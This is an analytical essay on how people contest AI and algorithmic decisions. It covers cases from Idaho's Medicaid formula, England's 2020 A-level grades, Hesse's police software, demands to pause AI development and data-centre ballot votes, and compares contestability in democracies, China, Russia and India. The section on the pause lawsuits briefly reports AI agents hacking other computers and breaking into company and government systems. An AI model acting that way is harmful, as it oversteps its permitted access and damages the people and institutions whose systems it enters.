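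They also sort the results into four levels: individuals may get compensation or a corrected decision, an institution may repair or withdraw its system, laws or policies may change, or little may happen. Broader changes sometimes come before individual remedies. For example, the chatbot company Character.AI restricted chats for minors before the lawsuits families had brought against it were resolved.

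### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of in institutions. The state's health department used a formula to set each person's yearly care budget from an individual assessment. In 2012 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued on behalf of 12 people in a case now known as *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The plaintiffs alleged that the department had cut their benefits by up to 40 per cent and refused to disclose the formula, saying it was a trade secret, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

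The department later offered to show them the formula if they kept it secret, but they refused (Associated Press, 2016). Without the formula, they would have had trouble proving that it was inaccurate. They argued instead that the state had denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something people are entitled to. The department's secrecy supported this argument, because people can't properly challenge a cut that nobody will explain.

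In March 2016 the court agreed that the tool was unreliable and arbitrary, that the notices were inadequate, and that people needed a suitable representative. The two sides then settled. The department promised a new tool, with a target of 2019, and the court later set a deadline of June 2022. The department missed both dates, for reasons set out in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025).

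One cause was a condition attached to federal pandemic funding. The department said it would have had to run the old and new assessments side by side until March 2024. It decided to wait without asking the court for more time.

The new tool led to another dispute over secrecy. The department had chosen a commercial assessment for it, with advice from a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers. In 2021 the plaintiffs asked for the assessment's user manual, but the publisher refused to release it. In August 2023 the court ruled that using the assessment while hiding the manual "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, so the department had to look for another assessment.

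In March 2025 the judge held the department in civil contempt for failing to take every reasonable step, though he said it was a close call. He ordered the department to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one year of monitoring. After more than 13 years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

The department was "back to square one" in January 2026, according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). That spring, legislators cut $21.8 million from payments to the companies that care for the people who had won the case. Some justified the cut by arguing that part of the money had been meant for the new tool and expanded services, which had not yet been delivered, according to the Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026).

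Pi and colleagues record the old tool as abandoned, but it was still in use in March 2025. The plaintiffs did win a temporary rule. Until the new tool is ready, everyone in the programme keeps the highest budget they have received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. For someone who would otherwise have lost 40 per cent of her care, this rule probably matters more than the unfinished replacement.

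### The 2020 A-level grades

In 2020, British students contested grades set by an algorithm and won within days. The grades were for A-levels, the exams that largely decide university places. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had asked teachers to predict each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. For larger classes, its algorithm used the ranking but not the predictions. It estimated the spread of grades a school should get, mainly from the school's past results, and assigned those grades to students in rank order.

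If nobody at a school had earned the top grade in physics for three years, this year's best physics student would probably miss it too, however good she was. Students in very small classes kept the grades their teachers predicted, which tended to be generous, and private schools had more of these classes.

When the results came out on 13 August 2020, many students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The government defended the algorithm, students protested in the streets, and some threatened to sue. On 17 August the government gave in and let students keep whichever was higher, the teacher's prediction or the algorithm's grade. Senior officials lost their jobs, and Parliament held an inquiry.

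After the correction, more than 38 per cent of A-level entries received one of the top two grades, up from about 25 per cent in 2019. This made it harder for universities to tell the strongest applicants apart, and left some with more students than they had planned for.

### Police data in Hesse

In 2017 Hesse became the first German state to introduce analysis software from the American company Palantir for its police. The system, called Hessendata, searches separate police databases at once and shows connections between people, places and events. A 2018 state law gave the police a legal basis for using it.

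People whose data turns up in a search normally don't find out, so they can't appeal. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a German civil rights organisation, avoided this problem by supporting a complaint against the law itself. People usually have to go through the lower courts before they reach Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. They can go there directly when a measure is secret, because they can't reasonably be expected to wait until they discover it, as the GFF lawyer Franziska Görlitz explains in *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (2026).

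In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court found the Hesse provision and a similar one in Hamburg unconstitutional because they let the police analyse too much data for too little reason (*Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*, 2023). The court struck down Hamburg's rule, which the police had not yet used, but gave Hesse until 30 September to amend its own. VOI reported in *German Constitutional Court Says The Use Of Automated Data Analysis By Police* that the court also said states could create a new legal basis for such analysis.

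Hesse amended its law, and the GFF filed a new complaint in 2024 because it thought the changes fell short. The police still use Hessendata every day, according to WNOZ's *Debatte über Polizei-Software «Hessendata» wieder im Fokus*. The state's interior minister says the software has helped prevent a terrorist attack. The licence is due to expire in 2027, but the police union expects an extension because it sees no European product of equal quality.

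Another state, North Rhine-Westphalia, responded to the ruling by widening its police powers. According to *Automatisierte Datenanalyse in NRW*, the new law allows self-learning systems and lets the police use data to train AI, and the state's data protection commissioner doubts that it is constitutional. In *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, Bäuerle (2026) counts two laws passed since the ruling that already face constitutional complaints.

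Pi and colleagues class the Hesse ruling as a structural result, the hardest kind to achieve. The ruling changed the law for the whole country, and the new complaints can rely on limits that the court set for the first time. But it didn't end the use of the software, and police in some places now have wider powers.

### Why the results differed

All three challenges had organised support and attracted attention, so having a coalition doesn't by itself explain the differences between them. The table compares the cases on other points.

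| | Idaho | A-levels | Hesse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Cuts to individual budgets | Lower grades for students across the country on one day | Little, because searches are secret |
| Alternative | A new assessment that the state had to find and introduce | Predictions that teachers had already made | Software that the police consider weaker |
| Who made the institution change | A federal court | The public | The Constitutional Court |
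| Result | Protected budgets, but no new tool | Algorithm withdrawn in four days | New legal limits, but the software stayed |

Whether an institution has an alternative available seems especially important. The British government could replace the grades almost at once because it already had another set. Idaho's department needed a new assessment, a publisher willing to disclose it, staff to carry it out and federal approval. Three other disputes in the study, over a vaccine allocation algorithm at Stanford and two chatbots, also ended within a year, and in each case the institution could easily stop using its system.

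But Pi and colleagues derived their five factors from the same 43 cases the factors are supposed to explain. Once a government has taken an alternative, it is easy to see that it had a good one. If ministers had refused to change course in August 2020, researchers might have explained their decision by their fear of grade inflation.

Workday and Clearview AI show how other factors can block redress. When Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination over its applicant screening, the company argued that it only supplied software and that employers made the decisions. An employer could just as easily reply that the software had screened out the applicant. In July 2024 the court let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, but the claim was still unresolved in early 2026. One advantage for applicants of suing the supplier is that a single case can cover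 rejections by many employers.

Clearview AI, an American company, collected photographs of people from the internet to build a face recognition service. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it a total of €95.7 million. It has largely avoided paying, arguing that it has no office or customers in the EU. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview's executives, who could face personal consequences if they travel to Europe.

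Clearview behaved differently in Canada, where it had police customers. It withdrew from the country in July 2020, while privacy commissioners were investigating it. Regulators seem to have more influence over a foreign company that has something to lose in their country.

### Demands to stop developing AI

Some people want to stop companies from building more powerful AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Thousands signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no pause followed.

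Pi and colleagues say this was because most of the harm lay in the future and the demand threatened the industry's main business. The letter also wasn't binding, and a company that paused alone would have risked falling behind its rivals.

The study treats the letter as finished in 2023, so it leaves out any slower effects. In October 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX voiced support for an industry-wide slowdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. OpenAI also said that autumn that it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. It is hard to credit the letter with this, because by then AI agents had broken into company and government systems, and the state of Florida had asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.

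On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The non-profits' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, describes the request as a freeze on the most advanced systems.

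They rely on California's unfair competition law and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or comfort of the community. As evidence they cite incidents in which AI agents hacked other computers, and the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy civilisation. They also say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. This matters because private plaintiffs can use the law only if they have lost money or property, and California's supreme court accepted in 2023 that an organisation's diverted staff time can count.

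The non-profits are in a stronger position than the people who signed the letter. They can point to harm that has already happened, they have named those responsible, and a California court can enforce an order against companies based there. But their demands would burden the companies at least as much as the letter's, and the catastrophe they most want to prevent has not happened. An earlier class action against OpenAI, described in Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*, also asked for a temporary freeze in 2023 and did not get one.

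The five factors therefore suggest that a complete halt is unlikely and that narrower limits have a better chance. Other lawsuits may test this. Florida's request for outside oversight is still pending, and eight other states want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. If the states win and the non-profits lose, that may be because the states asked for less, but it could also be because state attorneys general have legal powers that non-profits lack.

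### The votes on data centres

Opponents of data centres had far more success that month. On 3 November, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. Voters sided against the industry in all but one, according to a tally by CNBC and the election site Ballotpedia in the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

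Citizens rather than officials started more than half of them, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The article cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1. Residents worried about electricity bills, water and pollution. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80 per cent voted for restrictions.

Most of these places adopted measures milder than a ban on data centres, although some headlines reported that all of them had banned them. Many measures only limit projects above a certain size, often 25 megawatts of electrical demand, or pause approvals for a period such as 180 days, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. At least six places voted for outright bans, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). One Kansas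 measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it.

State law may protect projects that already have approval, and existing data centres could become more valuable as competitors find it harder to build. The 40 wins also don't show how the rest of the country would vote, because people mostly organise ballot measures where opposition is already strong. But they fit national opinion. In an August survey by the news site Heatmap, 75 per cent of respondents opposed data centres in their communities.

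These votes took place after Pi and colleagues published their study, so they are a fairer test of its factors than the original cases. Several of the factors fit the votes. Residents could picture the harm, they knew which company and council to blame, and they could vote no without the town having to replace anything.

The timing of the harm fits Pi and colleagues' account less well. They suggest that immediate demands for withdrawal may fail when harm has not yet fully materialised and the demand threatens an institution's core interests. Data centres are central to the AI industry's plans, and many of these voters were trying to stop projects before they were built. They won anyway because they made the decision themselves, whereas the signatories of the pause letter had to persuade the companies.

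The study contains similar cases. In 2024, residents of Peculiar, Missouri, fought a proposed $1.5 billion data centre, and their elected board removed data centres from the list of permitted land uses. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition in 2019, before the technology was widespread there. These cases suggest that challengers can overcome a lack of visible harm if they, or representatives who need their votes, control the decision. Pi and colleagues' claim that strength in one factor can't make up for weakness in another therefore seems too strong.

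Voters can also change their minds. In March 2024, San Franciscans voted to let the police adopt surveillance tools more freely and seek approval up to a year afterwards.

A local vote also achieves less than a pause would. If a company moves its data centre to the next county, the town avoids the noise and water use, but the company can still train the same model. Keeping the data centre out of town was the easiest demand to win here, but it does little for people who object to the AI itself.

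### Which lessons hold up

Pi and colleagues draw five lessons for people who want to contest AI. Two of them, making collective challenges easier and maintaining shared tools and records, are still mostly conjecture. The best support for them comes from Peculiar, where residents used campaign materials from a woman in Indiana who had defeated a similar project. That is encouraging, but the study doesn't compare campaigns with and without such help. Pi and colleagues leave open how to build and pay for these resources.

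Their advice to document harm and find out early who is responsible has more support. Workday's defence shows why applicants need to know who supplied the software as well as who rejected them. But evidence isn't enough without enforcement. European regulators documented Clearview's violations thoroughly and still couldn't collect their fines.

They also advise people to argue about fair procedure instead of getting drawn into a technical debate. This worked in Idaho and for teachers in Houston, whose school district had rated them with a secret formula. In 2017 the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers who couldn't challenge them. Both cases were against American public bodies, which owe people due process under the Constitution. Private companies generally don't, so patients suing UnitedHealth have had to rely mainly on the wording of their insurance policies. The A-level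 students did well with the simpler complaint that their grades were wrong.

The best-supported lesson for challengers is to plan for what happens after they win. Idaho's department missed its deadlines, Hesse's police kept their software under an amended law, and San Francisco loosened its rules. Challengers can prepare for some of these setbacks when they negotiate. If Idaho's settlement had required a public manual for any new assessment, the department might have ruled out the secret one at the start.

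## How does the need differ between democracies and other states?

The people who won these disputes had advantages that people in much of the world lack. Idaho's plaintiffs had a court that could hold a state department in contempt, British students had ministers who feared losing votes, and opponents of data centres could decide the matter themselves. Where rulers control the courts and the press, people who object to an AI system need other means, and they may be punished for using them.

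In *Polyarchy* (1971), the political scientist Robert Dahl compared regimes by their levels of participation and public contestation. Participation is how much of the population has a say in choosing and controlling the government. Public contestation is how freely people can oppose the government, for example by publishing criticism or forming a rival party. Challenging an AI system is a smaller act than opposing a government, but it requires many of the same freedoms.

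A state can allow political opposition without giving most people the vote, or the reverse. Eighteenth-century Britain had a lively parliamentary opposition, but very few people could vote. The Soviet Union gave every adult a vote but allowed almost no opposition. Dahl called states that do well on both "polyarchies" because he thought no real country was fully democratic.

One claim is that contesting AI protects the legitimacy of democratic government. Another is that people in other states need to contest AI more, because no election, free press or independent court corrects their government's mistakes, but that they have fewer ways to object and face greater risks when they do.

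### Does contestation protect democratic legitimacy?

One argument is that people in a democracy accept decisions they dislike partly because they can criticise them and vote out whoever made them. If a model makes a decision and officials can't explain it, voters have little basis for judging it. Opposition then becomes harder, even though no law forbids it.

The 1990 experiment on work targets suggests that a government can gain some legitimacy even from a procedure that changes nothing.

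Inviting public comment can also improve people's view of their government in non-democracies. China's national legislature invites comments on draft laws through a website. The political scientist Rory Truex showed the site to some Chinese internet users and found that they were more satisfied with the regime, and thought it more responsive, than users who had not seen it. This was true only of people with little education and few political connections.

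Real contestation can also reduce trust. The Dutch parents who exposed the childcare benefits scandal gave the public good reason to trust the tax administration less. *Political Trust in the New Age of Autocratization* (2026) argues that distrust has many legitimate places in a democracy, and Sztompka's paradox, discussed earlier, gives one reason why.

The claim is therefore stronger as a principle than as a prediction. On Pettit's theory, a government that people can't contest dominates them, however satisfied they are. But the theory doesn't imply that letting people contest its algorithms will make a government more popular.

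### Surveys of trust in AI

People in China report more trust in AI than people in the United States, which would suggest that China needs contestation less if reported trust were a good guide. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries whether they were willing to trust AI, for instance by relying on its output or giving it their data. Willingness was highest in Nigeria (79 per cent), India (76) and Egypt (71), and lowest in Finland (25).

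*Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) reports a smaller online survey by Edelman, a public relations firm, of about 1,000 people in each of five countries in October 2025. Edelman asked how much people trusted AI, without defining trust. The table compares the results for those five countries.

| | Willing to trust AI (Gillespie and colleagues) | Trust AI (Edelman) |
|---|---|---|
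| China | 68% | 87% |
| Brazil | 55% | 67% |
| United Kingdom | 42% | 36% |
| United States | 41% | 32% |
| Germany | 32% | 39% |

Germans trust AI less than Americans in one survey and more in the other, so the wording of the question matters and small gaps between countries mean little. Trust is higher in China than in the three richer countries by a margin too large to dismiss as an effect of wording.

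The type of government alone does not explain that lead. The gap between Norway (54 per cent) and Finland, both secure democracies, is wider than the gap between China and Brazil. Income seems to matter a good deal. In emerging economies 57 per cent of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 per cent in advanced ones. The figure was 62 per cent in South Africa, which holds competitive elections.

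The samples are also unusually well educated. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 76 per cent of respondents in China and 87 per cent in India had a university degree. The researchers found the same pattern after adjusting for age and education, but no adjustment can show how villagers who never go online would have answered.

Trust in AI differs from trust in the people who are supposed to control it. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) covers 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries. About eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with roughly four in ten or fewer in Chile, Colombia and Peru. Chile has freer elections than Pakistan, where the army has long intervened in politics, so people don't simply report more trust where they have more power over the government.

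### What high trust means where dissent is costly

Many people in China probably mean what they say about AI. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's summary of the Chinese survey results, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), 82 per cent said they had experienced or seen benefits from AI. But 51 per cent said they had also experienced or seen harm, compared with an average of 43 per cent across all 47 countries.

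The summary also reports that 69 per cent of respondents in China thought current safeguards were sufficient, though only 49 per cent were aware of any AI regulations or policies in their country. So at least a fifth of the Chinese respondents approved of the safeguards without knowing of any such rules. That looks more like general confidence than a judgement about AI, which is a reason to be cautious about the 69 per cent figure.

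Other surveys suggest that this confidence is general. Edelman (2026) found that 90 per cent of people in China trusted companies based in their own country and 73 per cent trusted foreign ones, compared with 60 and 44 per cent in the United States. Jones (2026), in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, reports that China was one of the few countries where trust in technology companies rose, and connects this with the country's controlled information and limited press freedom. When the press doesn't report companies' failures, people are less likely to lose trust over them.

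Some people may also be afraid to answer honestly. Researchers can estimate how many with a list experiment. They give one group three harmless statements and ask how many, but not which, each person agrees with. Another group gets the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 60 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement, and no individual has revealed an opinion. If 85 per cent agree when asked directly, about 25 per cent have probably hidden their view.

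In a 2019 study, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg ran four list experiments in China and found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick later found that more than 90 per cent of people said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but support was only 50 to 70 per cent in list experiments.

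Subtracting 25 points from Edelman's 87 per cent would be wrong, because criticising AI is much safer than criticising the Party. But a question about the government's own use of AI is also a question about the Party. Edelman asked people in the other four countries whether they trusted government leaders and regulators to tell the truth about AI, but left those questions out in China.

High trust in AI may reflect distrust in officials, a possibility that Flanders and Nungsari raise but can't test with their data. Someone who has had to bribe a clerk might well prefer a machine, but she would still need a way to object when it was wrong.

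### Rights against companies in China

On paper, people in China have rights that resemble those in Europe. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and bans companies from using them to charge some customers unreasonably different prices. If an automated decision significantly affects someone's rights and interests, she can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made only by automated means. She can sue a company that rejects her request. A company that harms someone by mishandling her data must pay damages unless it proves it was not at fault.

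Rules on recommendation algorithms followed in March 2022. Services have to explain the basic workings of their algorithms, let users switch off personalised recommendations, and give users a way to complain and a deadline for the reply. But they must also promote "mainstream" values, and those that could influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the state. The government wants to protect users from companies and also to control what users see.

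The best-known court victories rest on older law. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law lecturer in Hangzhou, sued a wildlife park that had begun to require face recognition from annual pass holders. The courts awarded him 1,038 yuan, about $160, and ordered the park to delete his data. In 2021 a court in Shaoxing awarded a customer about 4,800 yuan because the travel company Ctrip had charged her 2,889 yuan for a room that the hotel sold for less than half that price. The court treated this as consumer fraud, so she didn't have to prove what Ctrip's pricing algorithm had done.

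Regulators have far more power than individual claimants, and they choose when to use it. In July 2022 China's internet regulator fined the taxi app Didi 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for illegally collecting data. Breaking the algorithm rules normally carries a fine of at most 100,000 yuan. The Didi investigation had begun two days after the company sold shares in New York, reportedly against the regulator's wishes. The offences affected huge numbers of users, but their interests probably did not decide the timing.

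### The delivery riders

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps kept reducing the time they allowed riders. The limit for a three-kilometre trip had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Riders broke traffic laws to keep up, and the software used their faster times to set even shorter limits.

The article caused an outcry. Within a day the app Ele.me announced a button that let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer. Critics said this made customers responsible for the company's deadlines. In July 2021 seven government departments told platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" to set targets for riders. That September the largest platform, Meituan, published how it calculated delivery times, and it later said it would stop fining riders for lateness by the end of 2025.

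The Chinese government issued its guidelines ten months after the article, whereas Uber's drivers in Europe waited six years for the company to be fined. But Chinese riders can't enforce the guidelines themselves, so they depend on the government staying interested.

The authorities treated riders who organised very differently from the journalists. Chen Guojiang, a rider in Beijing, ran chat groups for thousands of other riders, gave them advice and posted videos criticising the platforms. Police detained him in February 2021 and held him for almost a year on suspicion of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". China allows only one trade union federation, which the Communist Party controls. Of Cohen and Suzor's three conditions for group challenges, Chinese riders most clearly lack the capability to organise.

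### Which complaints do Chinese officials answer?

Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu posted requests for help on the websites of 2,103 Chinese county governments to test how local officials respond to complaints. Each request was written as if by a citizen who was short of money and wanted to claim a welfare benefit. The researchers varied one sentence at random. In some versions the writer said that people in the same position might act together, in others that he would report the county to higher officials, and in others that he was a loyal Party member.

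About a third of counties replied to the plain request. Either threat raised that share by roughly eight to ten percentage points, while mentioning Party membership made no clear difference. Local officials apparently answer because their superiors punish them for unrest and neglect, and this pressure partly replaces the fear of losing an election.

Not everyone can count on officials to help. In an earlier experiment, Greg Distelhorst and Yue Hou sent requests to Chinese mayors' offices and found that the offices were a third less likely to help people with Muslim names. Elected politicians discriminate too. Daniel Butler and David Broockman found that American state legislators were about five percentage points less likely to answer an email from a man with a typically Black name.

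Complaints about companies can be very effective. Mark Buntaine and colleagues arranged for people across China to report factories that had broken pollution limits. Public complaints to the regulator on social media reduced later violations by about 62 per cent, while private complaints had a smaller effect. A public complaint about an unfair algorithm might work in a similar way, although a regulator can check factory emissions far more easily than a pricing model.

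A claimant may get an answer by hinting at a protest but may be arrested for holding one. When Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts posted messages on Chinese websites, censors often left up criticism of the government but were much more likely to remove posts about real collective action.

### Challenging the Chinese state

China's data protection law covers state bodies as well as companies. But a state body doesn't have to tell people that it is processing their data if telling them would interfere with its work, and when it breaks the law it answers mainly to its own superiors.

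Events in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou in 2022 show how much public anger can achieve in a state that isn't a democracy. Several rural banks had frozen their customers' savings, and depositors were travelling to the city to protest. When they arrived, the health app on their phones turned red, as if they had been exposed to Covid-19, and they couldn't use trains or enter public buildings. People across China were furious that officials had used a health measure against protesters. Within days, Party investigators found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and punished five of the officials.

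The depositors had forced the state to admit it had misused its software. But the punishment came from inside the Party, and no independent body examined who else could change the codes. When about a thousand depositors protested again in July, men in plain clothes beat some of them. The authorities then began repaying small savers. Public anger brought redress, but the depositors gained no right they could use next time.

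In Xinjiang, people could not even safely ask for an explanation when a police system flagged them. Human Rights Watch examined a police app there in 2019 and found that the system behind it flagged people, most of them Muslims, for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. Police investigated those it flagged and sent some to detention camps.

### *Glukhin v. Russia*

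Nikolay Glukhin was able to take his case to an international court. In August 2019 he rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester who faced up to five years in prison. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram. A week later they stopped Glukhin in the underground, and he says they told him facial recognition cameras had identified him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €280, for holding a one-man demonstration with an object without notifying the authorities.

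The applicant had difficulty proving that the police had used facial recognition to identify him, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. In July 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that he didn't need direct proof. It noted that the police had identified him quickly, and that the government had neither offered another explanation nor denied using the technology. Under this approach, a government can't defeat such a claim simply by keeping no records.

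The court unanimously found that Russia had violated his freedom of expression and his right to private life. It said using facial recognition against a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society governed by the rule of law, but it didn't forbid police to use the technology. It awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs.

The ruling seems to have changed nothing in Russia. The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the court, had expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. The court could still judge earlier events, but under a Russian law of June 2022, the country would not carry out rulings that became final after 15 March. Moscow kept its cameras, and a Reuters investigation in 2023 found that facial recognition had helped the police arrest hundreds of protesters.

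The case matters more in the council's remaining 46 member states, whose courts have to take it into account. Hungary's parliament still passed a law in March 2025 that let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, including Budapest's Pride march. Tens of thousands of people marched that June anyway.

Dahl thought that governments become more likely to tolerate opposition as suppressing it gets harder. Facial recognition makes suppression easier, because police no longer need an officer who can recognise a protester. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in 2023 that local governments in China bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that fewer protests followed. AI can therefore create a need for contestation while making it harder to protest.

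### Ration cards in Telangana

Many countries are neither secure democracies nor fully authoritarian. India holds elections that governments can lose, but the V-Dem Institute, which rates regimes, has classed it as an "electoral autocracy" because of pressure on the press and government critics. Other raters call it a flawed democracy.

The state of Telangana gives poor families cards for subsidised food. From 2016 it checked the cards with Samagra Vedika, a system that matches people's records across government databases. According to an investigation for Al Jazeera by Tapasya, Kumar Sambhav and Divij Joshi (2024), the state cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019 without notifying the families, though the software did not cause every cancellation. Bismillah Bee lost her card because the system had apparently matched her husband, a rickshaw driver, to a car owner with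 a similar name. She then had to convince officials that her family had no car.

The activist S.Q. Masood took the matter to India's Supreme Court, which ordered the state in April 2022 to check the cancelled cards in person. Nearly 492,000 families applied for a review. By July officials had processed about 206,000 of these applications and found 15,471 (7.5 per cent) of the families eligible. If the same share of all 1.86 million cancellations was wrong, about 140,000 families lost food they were entitled to. This estimate is rough because the families who applied may not be typical.

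An independent court, an activist and a free enough press gave these families far more help than the people in Xinjiang had. Voters also removed the state's ruling party in December 2023, though for many reasons. But the help came years after the families lost their food, and the number of families who applied for a review was only about a quarter of the number who had lost cards. Few of the families probably resembled the university graduates who made up most of India's sample in the trust survey.

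### Is the need greater outside democracies?

The best evidence that mistakes grow when checks are missing comes from famines rather than AI. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. During China's famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions, local officials reported enormous harvests that didn't exist, and the central government kept taking grain. Newspapers could not expose the false reports, and hungry villagers could not vote anyone out of office.

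Democracies are less reliable at correcting smaller mistakes, because voters and journalists who would notice a famine can easily miss an injustice to a few hundred people whom everybody believes to be thieves. Britain had elections, newspapers and independent courts throughout the Horizon scandal, and subpostmasters still spent two decades clearing their names.

The need for contestability depends on the kind of mistake as well as the kind of state. A Chinese customer with a complaint about an app may do as well as a European one, and sometimes better, because the government can order a company to change within months. Someone the police have flagged is much worse off in China or Russia than in Germany, where campaigners successfully challenged Hesse's police data law in court.

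| | Complaint about a company | Complaint about the state |
|---|---|---|
| China | Courts, regulators and public anger can all help, if riders or customers don't organise independently | Superiors may punish local officials, but no independent body can overrule the Party |
| Russia | Not covered by *Glukhin* | Domestic courts upheld the fine, and the government ignores the European ruling |
| Established democracy | Often slow, with rights that people can enforce themselves | Independent courts can stop a system, but may not hear from those it harms |

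The risk of punishment also affects whether objecting is worthwhile. Suppose a claimant has a 30 per cent chance of winning back 6,000, and objecting costs her 500 in time and fees. On average she gains 1,300, so she should object. If there is also a 2 per cent chance of a detention that would cost her 100,000 in lost work and harm to her family, she loses 700 on average and should keep quiet. A government can therefore silence many people by punishing very few, so we can learn little from a low number of complaints in such a state.

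### People with little power in democracies

Democracies also have residents in a weak position. Dahl's dimension of participation helps explain why, since most migrants can't vote in national elections, so politicians lose little by ignoring them.

The British Home Office used software from 2015 to sort visa applications into red, amber and green, partly by nationality. Officials examined red applications more strictly. Applicants didn't know their rating, and many lived abroad and could not have afforded a British lawyer. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove went to court on behalf of all of them. The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020, before the hearing. The applicants won because people with the right to campaign in Britain campaigned for them.

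People targeted by security agencies have a harder time contesting decisions, because the agency can often refuse to say whether it has any record of them. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, was handcuffed at San Francisco airport in 2005 because an FBI agent had filled in a form incorrectly and put her on the American no-fly list. She sued, and the government fought the case for years, arguing that the evidence was a state secret. In 2014 a judge ordered it to correct the mistake. No AI was involved, but a listing made by a model would be even harder to contest.

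Even in democracies, some people never get their challenge heard. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't prove that the government had intercepted their messages. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for national security. For people who can't bring a challenge themselves, a democracy's main advantage is that someone else can object on their behalf without being arrested.

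### Is contestability a Western ideal?

A critic could say that all this measures the world against a European idea, in which a lone individual with rights argues against an institution. In societies that value harmony and duty to others, telling people to object might damage relationships that protect them better than a tribunal would.

Research on trust in Africa gives the criticism some support. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) surveyed 157 people from 25 African countries who worked with or studied AI. Respondents often put communal relations above individual freedoms and said that the communities they grew up in had shaped their values. The words for trust also differ. The usual Yoruba translation, *gbekele*, means something like dependability, and the Tswana *tshepa* means expecting others to behave responsibly.

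They also describe the philosopher Cornelius Ewuoso's account of trust in African communitarian thought. In most Western accounts, one person trusts another based on evidence of competence. Ewuoso puts more weight on whether the trusted person means well and will try to meet expectations. In his account, trust also makes moral demands on both sides, so the trusted person becomes vulnerable too.

This could support contestability as easily as undermine it. If a benefits office asks for a claimant's trust and so takes on a duty to her, it can hardly ignore her when she says it has let her down. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) draws on the southern African philosophy of Ubuntu, which holds that people become persons through their relationships with others. It criticises the EU's approach for treating trust as something developers can build into a system and certify.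 It also calls mistrust a legitimate response to structural injustice, and calls for communities to be involved for as long as a system is in use.

Other values in the same tradition are less helpful to someone who objects. The 2025 survey paper lists conformity and group cohesion alongside honesty and respect. A young woman who challenges a system that her village elders have approved may also be challenging her community. Consulting communities doesn't solve this problem unless people can also disagree within them.

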